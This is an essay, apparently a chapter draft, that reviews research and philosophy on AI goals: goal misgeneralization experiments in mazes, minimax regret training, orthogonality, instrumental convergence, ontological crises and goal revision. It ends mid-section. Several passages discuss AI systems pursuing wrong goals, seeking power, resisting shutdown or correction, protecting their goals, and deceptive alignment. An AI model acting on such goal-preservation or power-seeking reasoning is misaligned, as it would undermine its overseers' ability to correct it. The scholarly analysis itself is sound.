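Experiments have shown that a trained agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, though it could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies.

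In that experiment, the coin was at the end of every training level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked what happens when levels with the coin elsewhere exist but are rare. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursued the wrong goal there could do badly on the right one.

A simulated mouse earns a return of at most 1 by reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes and somewhere else in the other 1%. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at most 0.01 less than the best policy. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it can produce this mouse. In new mazes where the cheese is never in that corner, the same mouse may earn almost nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general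 version of this result for training that maximizes average return.

They propose to minimize *regret* instead. For a policy π in a maze ℓ, regret is the difference between the best possible expected return and the return that π can expect:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)$$

The *minimax regret* objective looks for the policy with the lowest regret against an adversary, a second process that chooses the mazes to make regret as high as possible:

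$$\min_\pi\;\max_\Lambda\;G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The adversary chooses the distribution of training mazes, Λ. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary trains it on mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. A mouse that sees the whole maze could take the best route in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of this optimum loses at most 0.01 in any maze compared with the best route, even if the mix of mazes later changes.

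An adversary that minimized the mouse's return would work less well, because it could choose mazes where nobody can reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. An adversary that looks for high regret wouldn't favor these mazes, because their regret is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas on three kinds of maze. In each, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

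| Maze | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third maze, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest needs a key. Keys are scarce in the usual training levels, so collecting every key is a good strategy in them. But an agent that learns to value keys in themselves will waste time collecting unnecessary ones when there are ten keys and three chests. When too few training levels distinguished the two goals, ordinary training produced agents that did badly by the true goal and well by the wrong one, so their failure was not just confusion.

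The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. One stores and replays levels on which the agent has shown high regret. The other does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. As a practical estimate, the researchers used the best return the agent had achieved there. For comparison, they also calculated the exact value with a graph algorithm.

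In the first maze, every version of the method produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The adversary that edited levels and had access to the exact best return did well in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The editing adversary did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when it used the practical estimate of regret. This estimate depends on the agent's best past result, which was too low because an agent seldom gets a high return by luck with only three chests to open. The estimate therefore understated the agent's regret, and the adversary passed over the levels the agent most needed. When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

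The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. Someone using this method on the kitchen robot would need simulated kitchens in which the robot could turn the timer by hand, and a reward that stayed at zero when it did. The method would not protect someone who had thought of neither.

### Predicting an acquired goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would acquire from its training history. Their agents saw small mazes as images and received a reward of 1 for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, minus a small penalty for each step. Some agents trained on one object, while others trained on one and then a second, with 3 million steps on each. Some mazes also contained a distractor object that had no effect on reward.

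Brown and Young trained 298 agents. They then placed pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which object each agent reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue.

Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The goals these agents acquired were therefore more like rankings of objects than single targets.

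The rankings depended on what was easy for the network to pick up. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

Agents also kept earlier goals after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

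Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the goal until their total reaches a fixed level. A simplified version shows the idea, with the level at 1 and equal learning speeds:

| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
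| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the red cross has only another 0.5 to gain, which red and cross share equally. In the second row, the second stage does not lower the value of blue or diamonds, because neither appears in it.

The full model lets features differ in learning speed and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. In the fitted model, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red. The model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young counted only attempts in which the agent reached one of the two objects.

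Those percentages come from the data used to fit the model, which makes it look more accurate than it is. But its average error, on the measure used for fitting, was barely higher for training histories that Brown and Young had held back (0.153) than for the fitted data (0.151). Random guessing gave an error of 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also made useful predictions about agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, with an error of 0.204. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153 on the fitted data, almost as low as the full model's, so order explained little of the overall variation.

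The study used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each history. Shape probably had a strong effect because of how this kind of network processes images. A different system might therefore learn different goals from the same rewards, and its designer would have to measure which features it learns fastest.

### Fast learning for the wrong goal

A meta-learner could pursue the wrong goal more effectively than an ordinary learner. In the timer example, the outer loop may have produced a method for making timers ring. In a new home, the inner loop would then find the timer within minutes, learn how stiff the dial was, and remember both for the rest of the day.

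Hubinger and colleagues considered the networks of Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues the closest thing to mesa-optimizers in existing research, because each network seems to run its own learning procedure. It is less clear that these networks search for ways to meet an internal objective. A network can behave almost exactly like a Bayes-optimal agent by storing a good response to each summary of the evidence, without comparing any plans.

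The robot would earn no reward for turning the timer by hand, and a recurrent meta-learner would receive that zero as an input. Whether that input would correct the robot's behaviour depends on the training tasks. If reward followed every ring in training, the outer loop never scored the network's response to an unrewarded ring, so the network might change its behaviour or keep turning the timer. A learner trained by MAML has a better chance of correcting its behaviour, since it keeps adjusting its parameters to fit the new task's rewards. But the customer would have to keep supplying rewards that distinguished a meal from a ring.

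Designers can reduce this risk by varying what earns reward, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed the rewarded photograph from trial to trial. Turner's argument is also weakest for this kind of training. He concedes that a broad curriculum might strengthen computations about reward, because these are useful in every task, unlike those about mazes or sonnets. He adds that training would still favour the rewarded activities just as strongly.

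Bandit problems cannot show whether a meta-learner is a reward optimizer, because their only outcome is reward. To test this, an experimenter would have to give it tasks that also have a result in the world, such as a cooked meal, and then let it choose between the meal and the reward.

The LessWrong post *two notions of a goal* separates learning which states to aim for from choosing actions that reach them. It argues that only the choosing of actions continues after training ends, except in agents that never stop learning, such as people. A recurrent meta-learner doesn't fit this division neatly, because it can still learn from feedback which photograph to aim for after its parameters are frozen. The rule by which feedback sets its targets no longer changes, and that rule could have misgeneralized.

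Minimax regret protects a meta-learner less than it protects the mouse. The mouse sees the whole maze, but a meta-learner starts without knowing its task, so some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the learner in the earlier two-arm example has ten pulls, A always pays 0.6, and B always pays either 1 or 0. Always choosing A has a regret of 4 if B pays 1, and trying B first has a regret of 0.6 if B pays 0. The lowest worst-case regret is about 0.52, which the learner gets by trying B first with a probability of 87% and otherwise always choosing A. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee for such cases, but it has to allow for this unavoidable regret.

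The objective also changes what the learner does on familiar tasks. If B were rewarded in only one task in a thousand, the policy with the best average return would never try it. The minimax regret policy would still try it 87% of the time, because that policy doesn't depend on how common each task is. A designer who chose minimax regret would get protection against a wrong goal but worse average results.

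Neither maze study tested an inner loop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced their network's memory component with a layer that has no memory, and Brown and Young's network had no memory either. Their agents therefore could not learn anything new within a maze after training.

### Do the results apply to larger systems?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, such as the agent that collected keys and ignored chests, or one that learned to chop trees quickly where they were plentiful and then cut down all the trees in new environments. He accepts that some misgeneralization may occur in more capable systems and escape detection. But he argues that it becomes rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, much as it does in people. He also says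 no existing example comes close to the degree of misgeneralization that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

He supports this with a test on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He asked whether it would collect keys without opening chests in a game that rewards opened chests. It answered that it would not, because hoarding keys would be counterproductive. It also refused to give everyone tumours as a faster way to find a cure for cancer.

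The answers show that the model understood the goals, but they are weaker evidence of how it would act. The prompt stated that the game rewarded opening chests, while the agents in the mazes had to infer this from rewards that fit two goals. A system can also understand an objective without adopting it, as in deceptive alignment. A better test would give the model a long task in which the right goal and a wrong one led to different actions, without saying which goal was right.

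The maze experiments partly support Thorstad's point about variety, but the variety has to include levels where the candidate goals require different actions. Ordinary training worked once there were enough of these levels, whereas a million extra mazes with cheese in the corner would not have helped. In Brown and Young's study, agents trained on more features went on to pursue more kinds of object. Broader training in that sense gave them more goals without making any of them more exact.

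Brown and Young note that companies train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates chosen examples, then learns from people's judgements and from tasks with checkable answers. Some of these stages aim to shape its values. If language models behaved like the maze agents, values from early stages would survive later ones, and a late stage might strengthen old values more than it created new ones. Brown and Young did not test this on language models. They cite Betley and colleagues, who found that training a language model on a narrow task made it misaligned much more broadly, so a late stage can also affect behaviour far outside the subject it covers.

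According to Brown and Young, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to infer language models' values from the preferences the models express about hypothetical scenarios. The maze agents had to reach one of the objects, but these models only stated their preferences, which may differ from what they do. Brown and Young also cite studies which found that some models working as agents took risky or harmful steps to complete harmless tasks. Observing such a step doesn't identify the model's goal either, because the step might serve the assigned task or a different goal.

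When a system's behaviour fits several goals, evidence from inside the system could help show which one it pursues. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues that found circuits related to motivation inside a maze-solving network. An engineer who found a similar circuit in the kitchen robot could check whether it responded to food or to the sound of the timer before putting the robot in a kitchen where the difference mattered.

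## Does greater intelligence imply any particular goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis* that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which a possible mind could occupy nearly any point. If the thesis is right, a robot that acquired the goal of making oven timers ring might become far more intelligent and still pursue that goal, even if its owner hoped it would see the goal as pointless and start cooking. Bostrom's best-known example is a superhumanly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

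"Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, and compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's 1739 claim that reason and morality are independent. On Hume's view, a cook can work out by reasoning that more salt will make the soup saltier, but she will add it only if she wants saltier soup. Armstrong considers the orthogonality thesis narrower than Hume's claim, because it concerns only problem-solving ability and final goals. He notes that Bostrom also defended the thesis without assuming that Hume was right about motivation.

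### Replacing the goal

The main argument for the thesis uses a hypothetical planner. It has a model of what each action leads to, a *utility function* that gives every outcome a number, and a search procedure that finds the plan with the highest expected number. An engineer can replace the utility function without changing the model or the search, so a planner that was good at getting dinner served would become equally good at preventing it. Small systems of this kind already exist. For example, the learners of Jin and colleagues first explore an environment and can then plan for any reward function they are given.

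Many systems, including Armstrong's examples of neural networks and people, have no separate utility function to replace, so he offers other arguments to cover them. In one, he imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that wants to achieve some goal G in our world and tries to design a machine of ordinary size to pursue it. If the agent could design one, such a machine can exist, even though the agent itself can't. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could pursue G must therefore hold that this agent would fail, and that a human society determined to build the machine would fail even with a million years to do it.

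Armstrong also argues from the variety of human motives. People have included saints, serial killers and self-cannibals, and he thinks that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can probably give it almost any goal that a person has had. Highly intelligent people have also differed in their ethics. His examples of scientists range from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

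Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't act on it. A robot that achieved the goal of sincerely believing that water boils at 50°C would be worse at cooking. He therefore defends a narrower thesis that excludes goals that are unworkably complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

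### Possible, buildable and likely

People often run together three claims about minds that combine high intelligence with strange goals:

1. Such minds are possible.
2. They are no harder to build than other minds of the same intelligence, apart from any difficulty in specifying the goal itself.
3. They are likely to arise.

The construction supports the first claim well. It also supports the second for planners whose utility function an engineer can swap, but most current systems get their abilities from training. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that reinforcement learning is similar, because engineers can train a system to do well by more or less any reward function. He points to programs that became very good at exploiting badly written rewards in video games, for instance by circling forever to collect points.

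Dung notes, however, that the reward must not be too rare, and he leaves open whether every reward function could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Some clearly couldn't, since a robot rewarded only for standing still would earn the full reward without learning to cook. Its maker could first train it to cook and then to stand still, but that takes an extra stage and might not preserve its skills. The second claim is therefore doubtful for trained systems, even if the first is true.

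The third claim needs separate evidence about what developers want, how they train systems, and which goals those systems acquire. A pack of cards can be in any order, but the likelihood of any particular order depends on whether someone shuffled the pack. Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### Would a superintelligence be moral?

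A *superintelligence*, a system vastly more intelligent than people, would presumably also be better at moral reasoning. Dung examines two arguments that its goals would therefore be good.

The first argument draws on Peter Railton, who suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, highly intelligent systems will by default also acquire moral abilities. Dung replies that having moral abilities does not give a system a motive to act morally. The timer robot might write excellent ethics essays and still have no reason, given its goal, to stop ringing timers.

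Dung recognises that Railton's idea is still relevant to which minds are likely. But the evidence comes from people, whose social and intellectual abilities develop together in childhood. In a machine trained differently, these abilities might not be connected in the same way.

The second argument, from Olle Häggström, combines three views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral claims. The first is *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second is that these truths can be known, so a superintelligence would know them. The third is *moral internalism*, which in the strong form that Dung considers is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Together, these views seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

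In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also accept only a weaker form, in which a moral judgment motivates only people who are, say, practically rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither.

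Dung's main reply grants strong internalism. Internalists usually allow that there can be *amoralists*, such as a professor who understands moral theory perfectly but feels no pull to follow it. They deny that the professor's statement "I ought to keep my promise" expresses a genuine moral judgement. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong while killing people to make paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

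A realist could answer that this machine is not fully intelligent, since there are truths it can't sincerely judge to be true. That answer makes the conclusion true by widening the definition of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns the ability to predict events and carry out plans, and the machine could still do both as well as one that made moral judgements.

### Two kinds of intelligence

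Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could destroy humanity. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

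Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise concerns *general intelligence*, like a person's but greater, while the second concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to a given goal. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A system with only instrumental intelligence could not, but they doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. AlphaZero, for example, plays board games at a superhuman level but has no information about the world beyond the board. The argument is invalid if its premises use different notions of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if both use the same notion.

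Dung answers that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Such a mind could satisfy both premises at once, because its ability to reflect is part of its general intelligence, while its goal determines how it uses that ability. Müller and Cannon reply to such suggestions by pointing out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that reflection can change a goal, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible mind with general intelligence would keep its goal.

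The objection is stronger against the third claim. Anyone who argues that AI is likely to be dangerous has to show that the systems people actually build would keep harmful goals after reflecting on them, and that doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

### Which goals would competition favour?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence need not produce human morality. It disputes that a system which reflects on itself and continues to improve would keep such a narrow goal. It argues that, among agents competing in rich environments, those that value intelligence and keeping options open for their own sake have an advantage, so if intelligence leads towards any final goal, that goal is more intelligence.

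The argument depends on the disadvantages of a narrow goal. The paperclip maker has to translate "paperclip" into new terms whenever its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that have neither burden. One objection is that it could postpone making paperclips and first pursue knowledge and resources as means to that end. It would then behave almost exactly like a rival that valued them for their own sake, and competition can only favour differences that affect behaviour.

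Even a small remaining disadvantage could matter over time. Suppose the paperclip maker and another agent start with equal resources, but the paperclip maker's grow by 9.9% per round and the other agent's by 10%. The other agent holds about 71% of the total after 1,000 rounds and about 99% after 5,000. It would not gain this lead if the paperclip maker had no disadvantage or if competition ended early. The essay gives reasons to expect a disadvantage but doesn't measure it.

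*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says the strongest objection to its view is that one system might defeat all the others and end competition early. It replies that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. But a winner that needs intelligence could still value it purely as a means, and no rival would be left to punish it for doing so.

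The essay also cites human history, in which evolution gave our ancestors drives for food, status and exploration, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider. The hungry and thirsty agent of Singh and colleagues supports part of this story, since it did best when it was rewarded for drinking, even though drinking was only a means to eating. But Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would not need such a reward. The pressure to turn means into ends may therefore weaken as agents become more capable.

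Selection need not favour intelligence either; whether it does depends on the environment. One reader of the essay points to ants, which are very successful, and suggests that programs that use few resources and copy themselves quickly could defeat clever ones by being numerous and varied. A participant in the discussion replies that ants do not compete with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

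The general answer to selection arguments is that they concern which minds arise, not which are possible. The essay accepts this, so its argument challenges only the stronger claims that people attach to the thesis. It also lists findings that would count against its argument, such as highly capable models that keep their literal training targets even when their representation of the world changes greatly.

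### Values as a filter

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also begins from natural selection but argues that current large language models lack any drive to survive or dominate, because they have no history of self-maintenance. Selection gave animals internal stand-ins for itself, such as a taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Language models instead take their goals from users' prompts and their values from the human writing they were trained on.

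Heylighen claims that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because their knowledge and values are inseparable. His argument starts from the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent system must therefore ignore nearly all of its options. People's values help them do this, and Heylighen thinks that language models learn the same filter from text. He argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

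Heylighen is right that no system can search every option, but the filter that narrows the search doesn't have to be moral. AlphaZero narrows its search in chess with a single goal. Heylighen considers such methods hard to extend beyond narrow problems, but Ishii had the ordinary human sense of what is relevant and used it to plan atrocities. The broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found suggests that later training can also change a language model's values without removing its knowledge. Heylighen's account fits what a model is likely to do after learning from text, but it doesn't show that the model's knowledge could not serve other goals.

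### Can action be rational without a goal?

All these arguments depend on the premise that a rational agent has final goals. *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in The Gradient, denies this. It argues that rational people align their actions with *practices* rather than directing them at final goals. Practices are networks of actions, habits, standards and resources that develop and promote themselves. The essay recommends that AI systems deliberate in a similar way.

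Cooking is a practice in this sense. A good cook tastes before salting and keeps her cutting board clean because that is how to cook well, and what counts as cooking well changes as cooks learn from each other. She may be unable to name an outcome that everything she does maximises. If most rational action is like this, a graph with "final goal" as one axis describes human minds poorly.

Intelligent agents with goals are still possible, since engineers can build the planner with the replaceable utility function. Agents that followed practices might not be benign either. Armstrong mentions that many people once enjoyed torture and executions as public spectacles, and executioners had their own skills and standards.

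A reader commenting on The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objects that its framework treats outside standards as degrading a practice, yet would impose human standards on machines regardless of any standards their own operation might develop. The commenter still accepts human virtues as the best available substitute, because nobody knows what a machine's own practices would look like.

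### Shared means, different ends

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals even if their final goals differ, because those intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual examples are surviving, acquiring resources, gathering information and preserving one's current goal.

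Needing the same resource doesn't give agents a common final goal. A cooking robot and a cleaning robot both need a charged battery, but one uses it to cook and the other to clean. If someone offered to do all the cooking forever in exchange for the battery, the cooking robot should accept, whereas an agent that valued charge for its own sake would refuse.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how far these shared means let us predict what an agent will do when we don't know its final goal. He models this ignorance with a *random agent*, which maximises expected utility but draws its utilities from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over any other. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

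Suppose a robot has random preferences, never ranks two dishes equally, and can enter either a kitchen that allows any of three dishes or one that allows the same three and a fourth. It has a one in four chance of liking the fourth dish best, in which case it picks the second kitchen. Otherwise the kitchens are equally good to it and it tosses a coin. It therefore picks the second kitchen, which is the more powerful position, 62.5% of the time. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative offers and more.

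Some kinds of power attract every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If a fault replaces the robot's chosen dish with a random dish half the time, and a free repair would reduce this to a tenth of the time, the repair helps the robot whichever dish it prefers. Tarsney shows that any agent that isn't indifferent will almost certainly choose an increase in power that extends its options in every direction like this, and would even accept some risk to get it.

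Most real choices involve trade-offs, and then power can't always be ranked. Suppose there are four possible dishes and an agent has two options:

| | Rule out one dish, then get one of the other three at random | Raise one dish's chance to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every dish but one | **1** | 5/6 |
| Likes only one dish | 1/3 | **1/2** |

The numbers are the chances of getting a dish that the agent likes. An agent that is easy to please chooses the first option, and one that is hard to please chooses the second. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

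He thinks convergence is most informative about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may reveal little about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other things they may want. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. For example, if several friends would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

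Thorstad separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue that thing. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

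He also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It implies that, for most ways of rearranging the rewards among possible situations, the best policy keeps more options open. Suppose a robot could end up switched off, cooking or cleaning, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 assigned in some order. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of the six orders, so most orders favour staying on. Thorstad objects that a robot acts on the rewards it actually has, and the other arrangements reveal little about those.

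He imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can move between but never leave. If there were 100 of these states alongside cooking and cleaning, 98% of arrangements would give a Dreamland state the highest value. If the counting argument works, designers could lure dangerous machines into Dreamland. But if a sophisticated machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly equivalent, counting arrangements doesn't predict whether it would choose Dreamland or whether it would resist being switched off.

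Both Tarsney and Thorstad discuss the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that some means are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney answers part of this doubt by showing that power is convergent under certain definitions. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and his results for agents with random goals no longer apply if designers give systems an aversion to seizing power.

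### When the world-model changes

Preserving a goal may be difficult even for an agent that tries. A goal has to refer to things in the agent's model of the world, and learning can replace that model. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

Suppose the kitchen robot's first model has only two states for a dish, "done" and "not done", and its goal is to produce as many done dishes as possible. So far, every dish that was brown outside was also hot inside, and the robot's model never distinguished the two. It then learns a better model with separate variables for colour and inner temperature. It has time either to sear 12 steaks, which will be brown but cool inside, or to steam 8 fish, which will be pale but hot inside. The value of each plan depends on how the robot translates "done":

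| Translation of "done" | 12 seared steaks | 8 steamed fish |
|---|---|---|
| Brown outside | **12** | 0 |
| Hot inside | 0 | **8** |
| Half a point for each | **6** | 4 |

All three translations agree on every dish the robot made before. The new model is more accurate, but that doesn't determine which translation preserves the goal.

The robot could look for the new states that behave most like the old ones. Its first model might have predicted that people eat done dishes and send the others back. If guests eat most of the pale fish and return most of the steaks, the robot could conclude that temperature is the better translation of "done". This method works only if something in the new model plays a similar role. If the robot's goal had been to keep kitchen spirits happy and its new model contained no spirits, the goal might have no translation.

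So learning can force an agent to change its goal, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is right that a goal isn't independent of the rest of a mind. But the example gives no reason to think that agents with different goals would arrive at the same one. A robot that wanted raw dishes would have to choose between the same translations and end up wanting the opposite.

### Would an intelligent system revise its final goal?

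Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI could come to decide for itself what its goals will be, because it might change its final goal as its understanding of the world developed. Philosophers usually mean this when they call an agent autonomous, whereas engineers use the word for a machine that can pursue its goal without human guidance.

The standard reply is that the system would protect its present goal. A machine that maximises paperclips has reason to refuse the goal of minimising them, because it can predict that adopting that goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung accepts this in normal cases but notes exceptions. If the cooking robot's owner will scrap it unless it also comes to care about clean worktops, adopting the new goal would lead to more dinners than refusing.

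People regularly revise their goals, so defenders of this reply need to explain why machines would be different. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is hard to reconcile with people who fast to death for a cause. Alternatively, people and machines may differ because a separately specified reward function determines the goals of many AI systems. That explanation fits a planner with a fixed utility function better than a trained network, whose goal may be spread across the same parameters as its knowledge.

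A system could also drift from its goal without deciding to. *The self-organization of goals*, a section of the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes how this could happen in NARS, a reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge and too few resources. NARS derives subgoals from its original goals and processes them independently, because tracking every derivation would take too many resources. A subgoal can therefore outlast the goal it was meant to serve, or even interfere with it. Goertzel's acquaintances who came to love their dull jobs went through the same change, which the book calls *goal alienation*. The book considers this unavoidable in any truly intelligent system, but also holds that intelligence is neutral between values.

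The protection argument is therefore strongest for an agent that has a clearly defined goal, can foresee how a change would affect that goal, and controls its own development. An agent that keeps forgetting why it adopted its subgoals may not notice such a change. The robot with the steaks and the fish, by contrast, could be determined to protect its goal and still not know whether that meant brown dishes or hot ones.

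## Can a built learner have a purpose of its own?

A system that guards or revises its goal may still have got that goal from somebody else. Immanuel Kant drew the classic contrast, between a watch and a tree, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). The wheels of a watch exist for the sake of one another but don't produce one another. The watch's purpose comes from the watchmaker, who made all the wheels to a plan, and the watch can't replace a lost wheel. A tree's parts serve the tree itself. It makes its own leaves, and they keep it alive, so stripping them repeatedly would kill it. Kant called a thing whose parts produce and sustain one another a *natural end*.

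Kant thought that people can't make sense of organisms without judging them as if they were organised for an end. He thought this showed how we have to investigate organisms, not what ultimately explains them, and he did not claim to have found purposes in nature.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's related distinction between natural things and artefacts to AI. An oak grows, feeds and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed has no tendency of its own to become or remain a bed. If the bed burns, that is because it is wood. Fourie classes AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from design, training and use, however rich their internal workings. Different people may also impose different ends on the same system, as when the firm that trained the kitchen robot's network, the shop that rents out the robot and the customer all want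 different things from it.

In Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, a condition is necessary because an end can't be reached without it. A robot that has to cook all evening needs a charged battery, so it may guard its charger even though nobody asked it to. On Fourie's analysis, this tendency follows from the end that people imposed. It is therefore poor evidence that the robot has a purpose of its own. Other tendencies can arise by accident from the combination of a training method, a user's request and the surroundings.

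Calling something an artefact does not settle what it would need to have a purpose of its own. Four later accounts offer tests that apply to anything, regardless of who made it. The table shows the result of each test for a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and a trained meta-learner such as the kitchen robot's.

| Account | Test for purpose | Thermostat | Bacterium | Meta-learner |
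|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Does its distance from a goal control what it does next? | Yes, together with the boiler | Yes | Yes, when it corrects its errors |
| Selection history | Is it the way it is because of what this did in the past? | Only a function from its designer | Yes | Yes, if training counts as selection |
| Interpretation | Does describing it by a goal help an observer? | For the resident, not the repairer | Usually | Usually |
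| Self-maintenance | Does its own activity keep it in existence? | No | Yes | No |

### Steering by error

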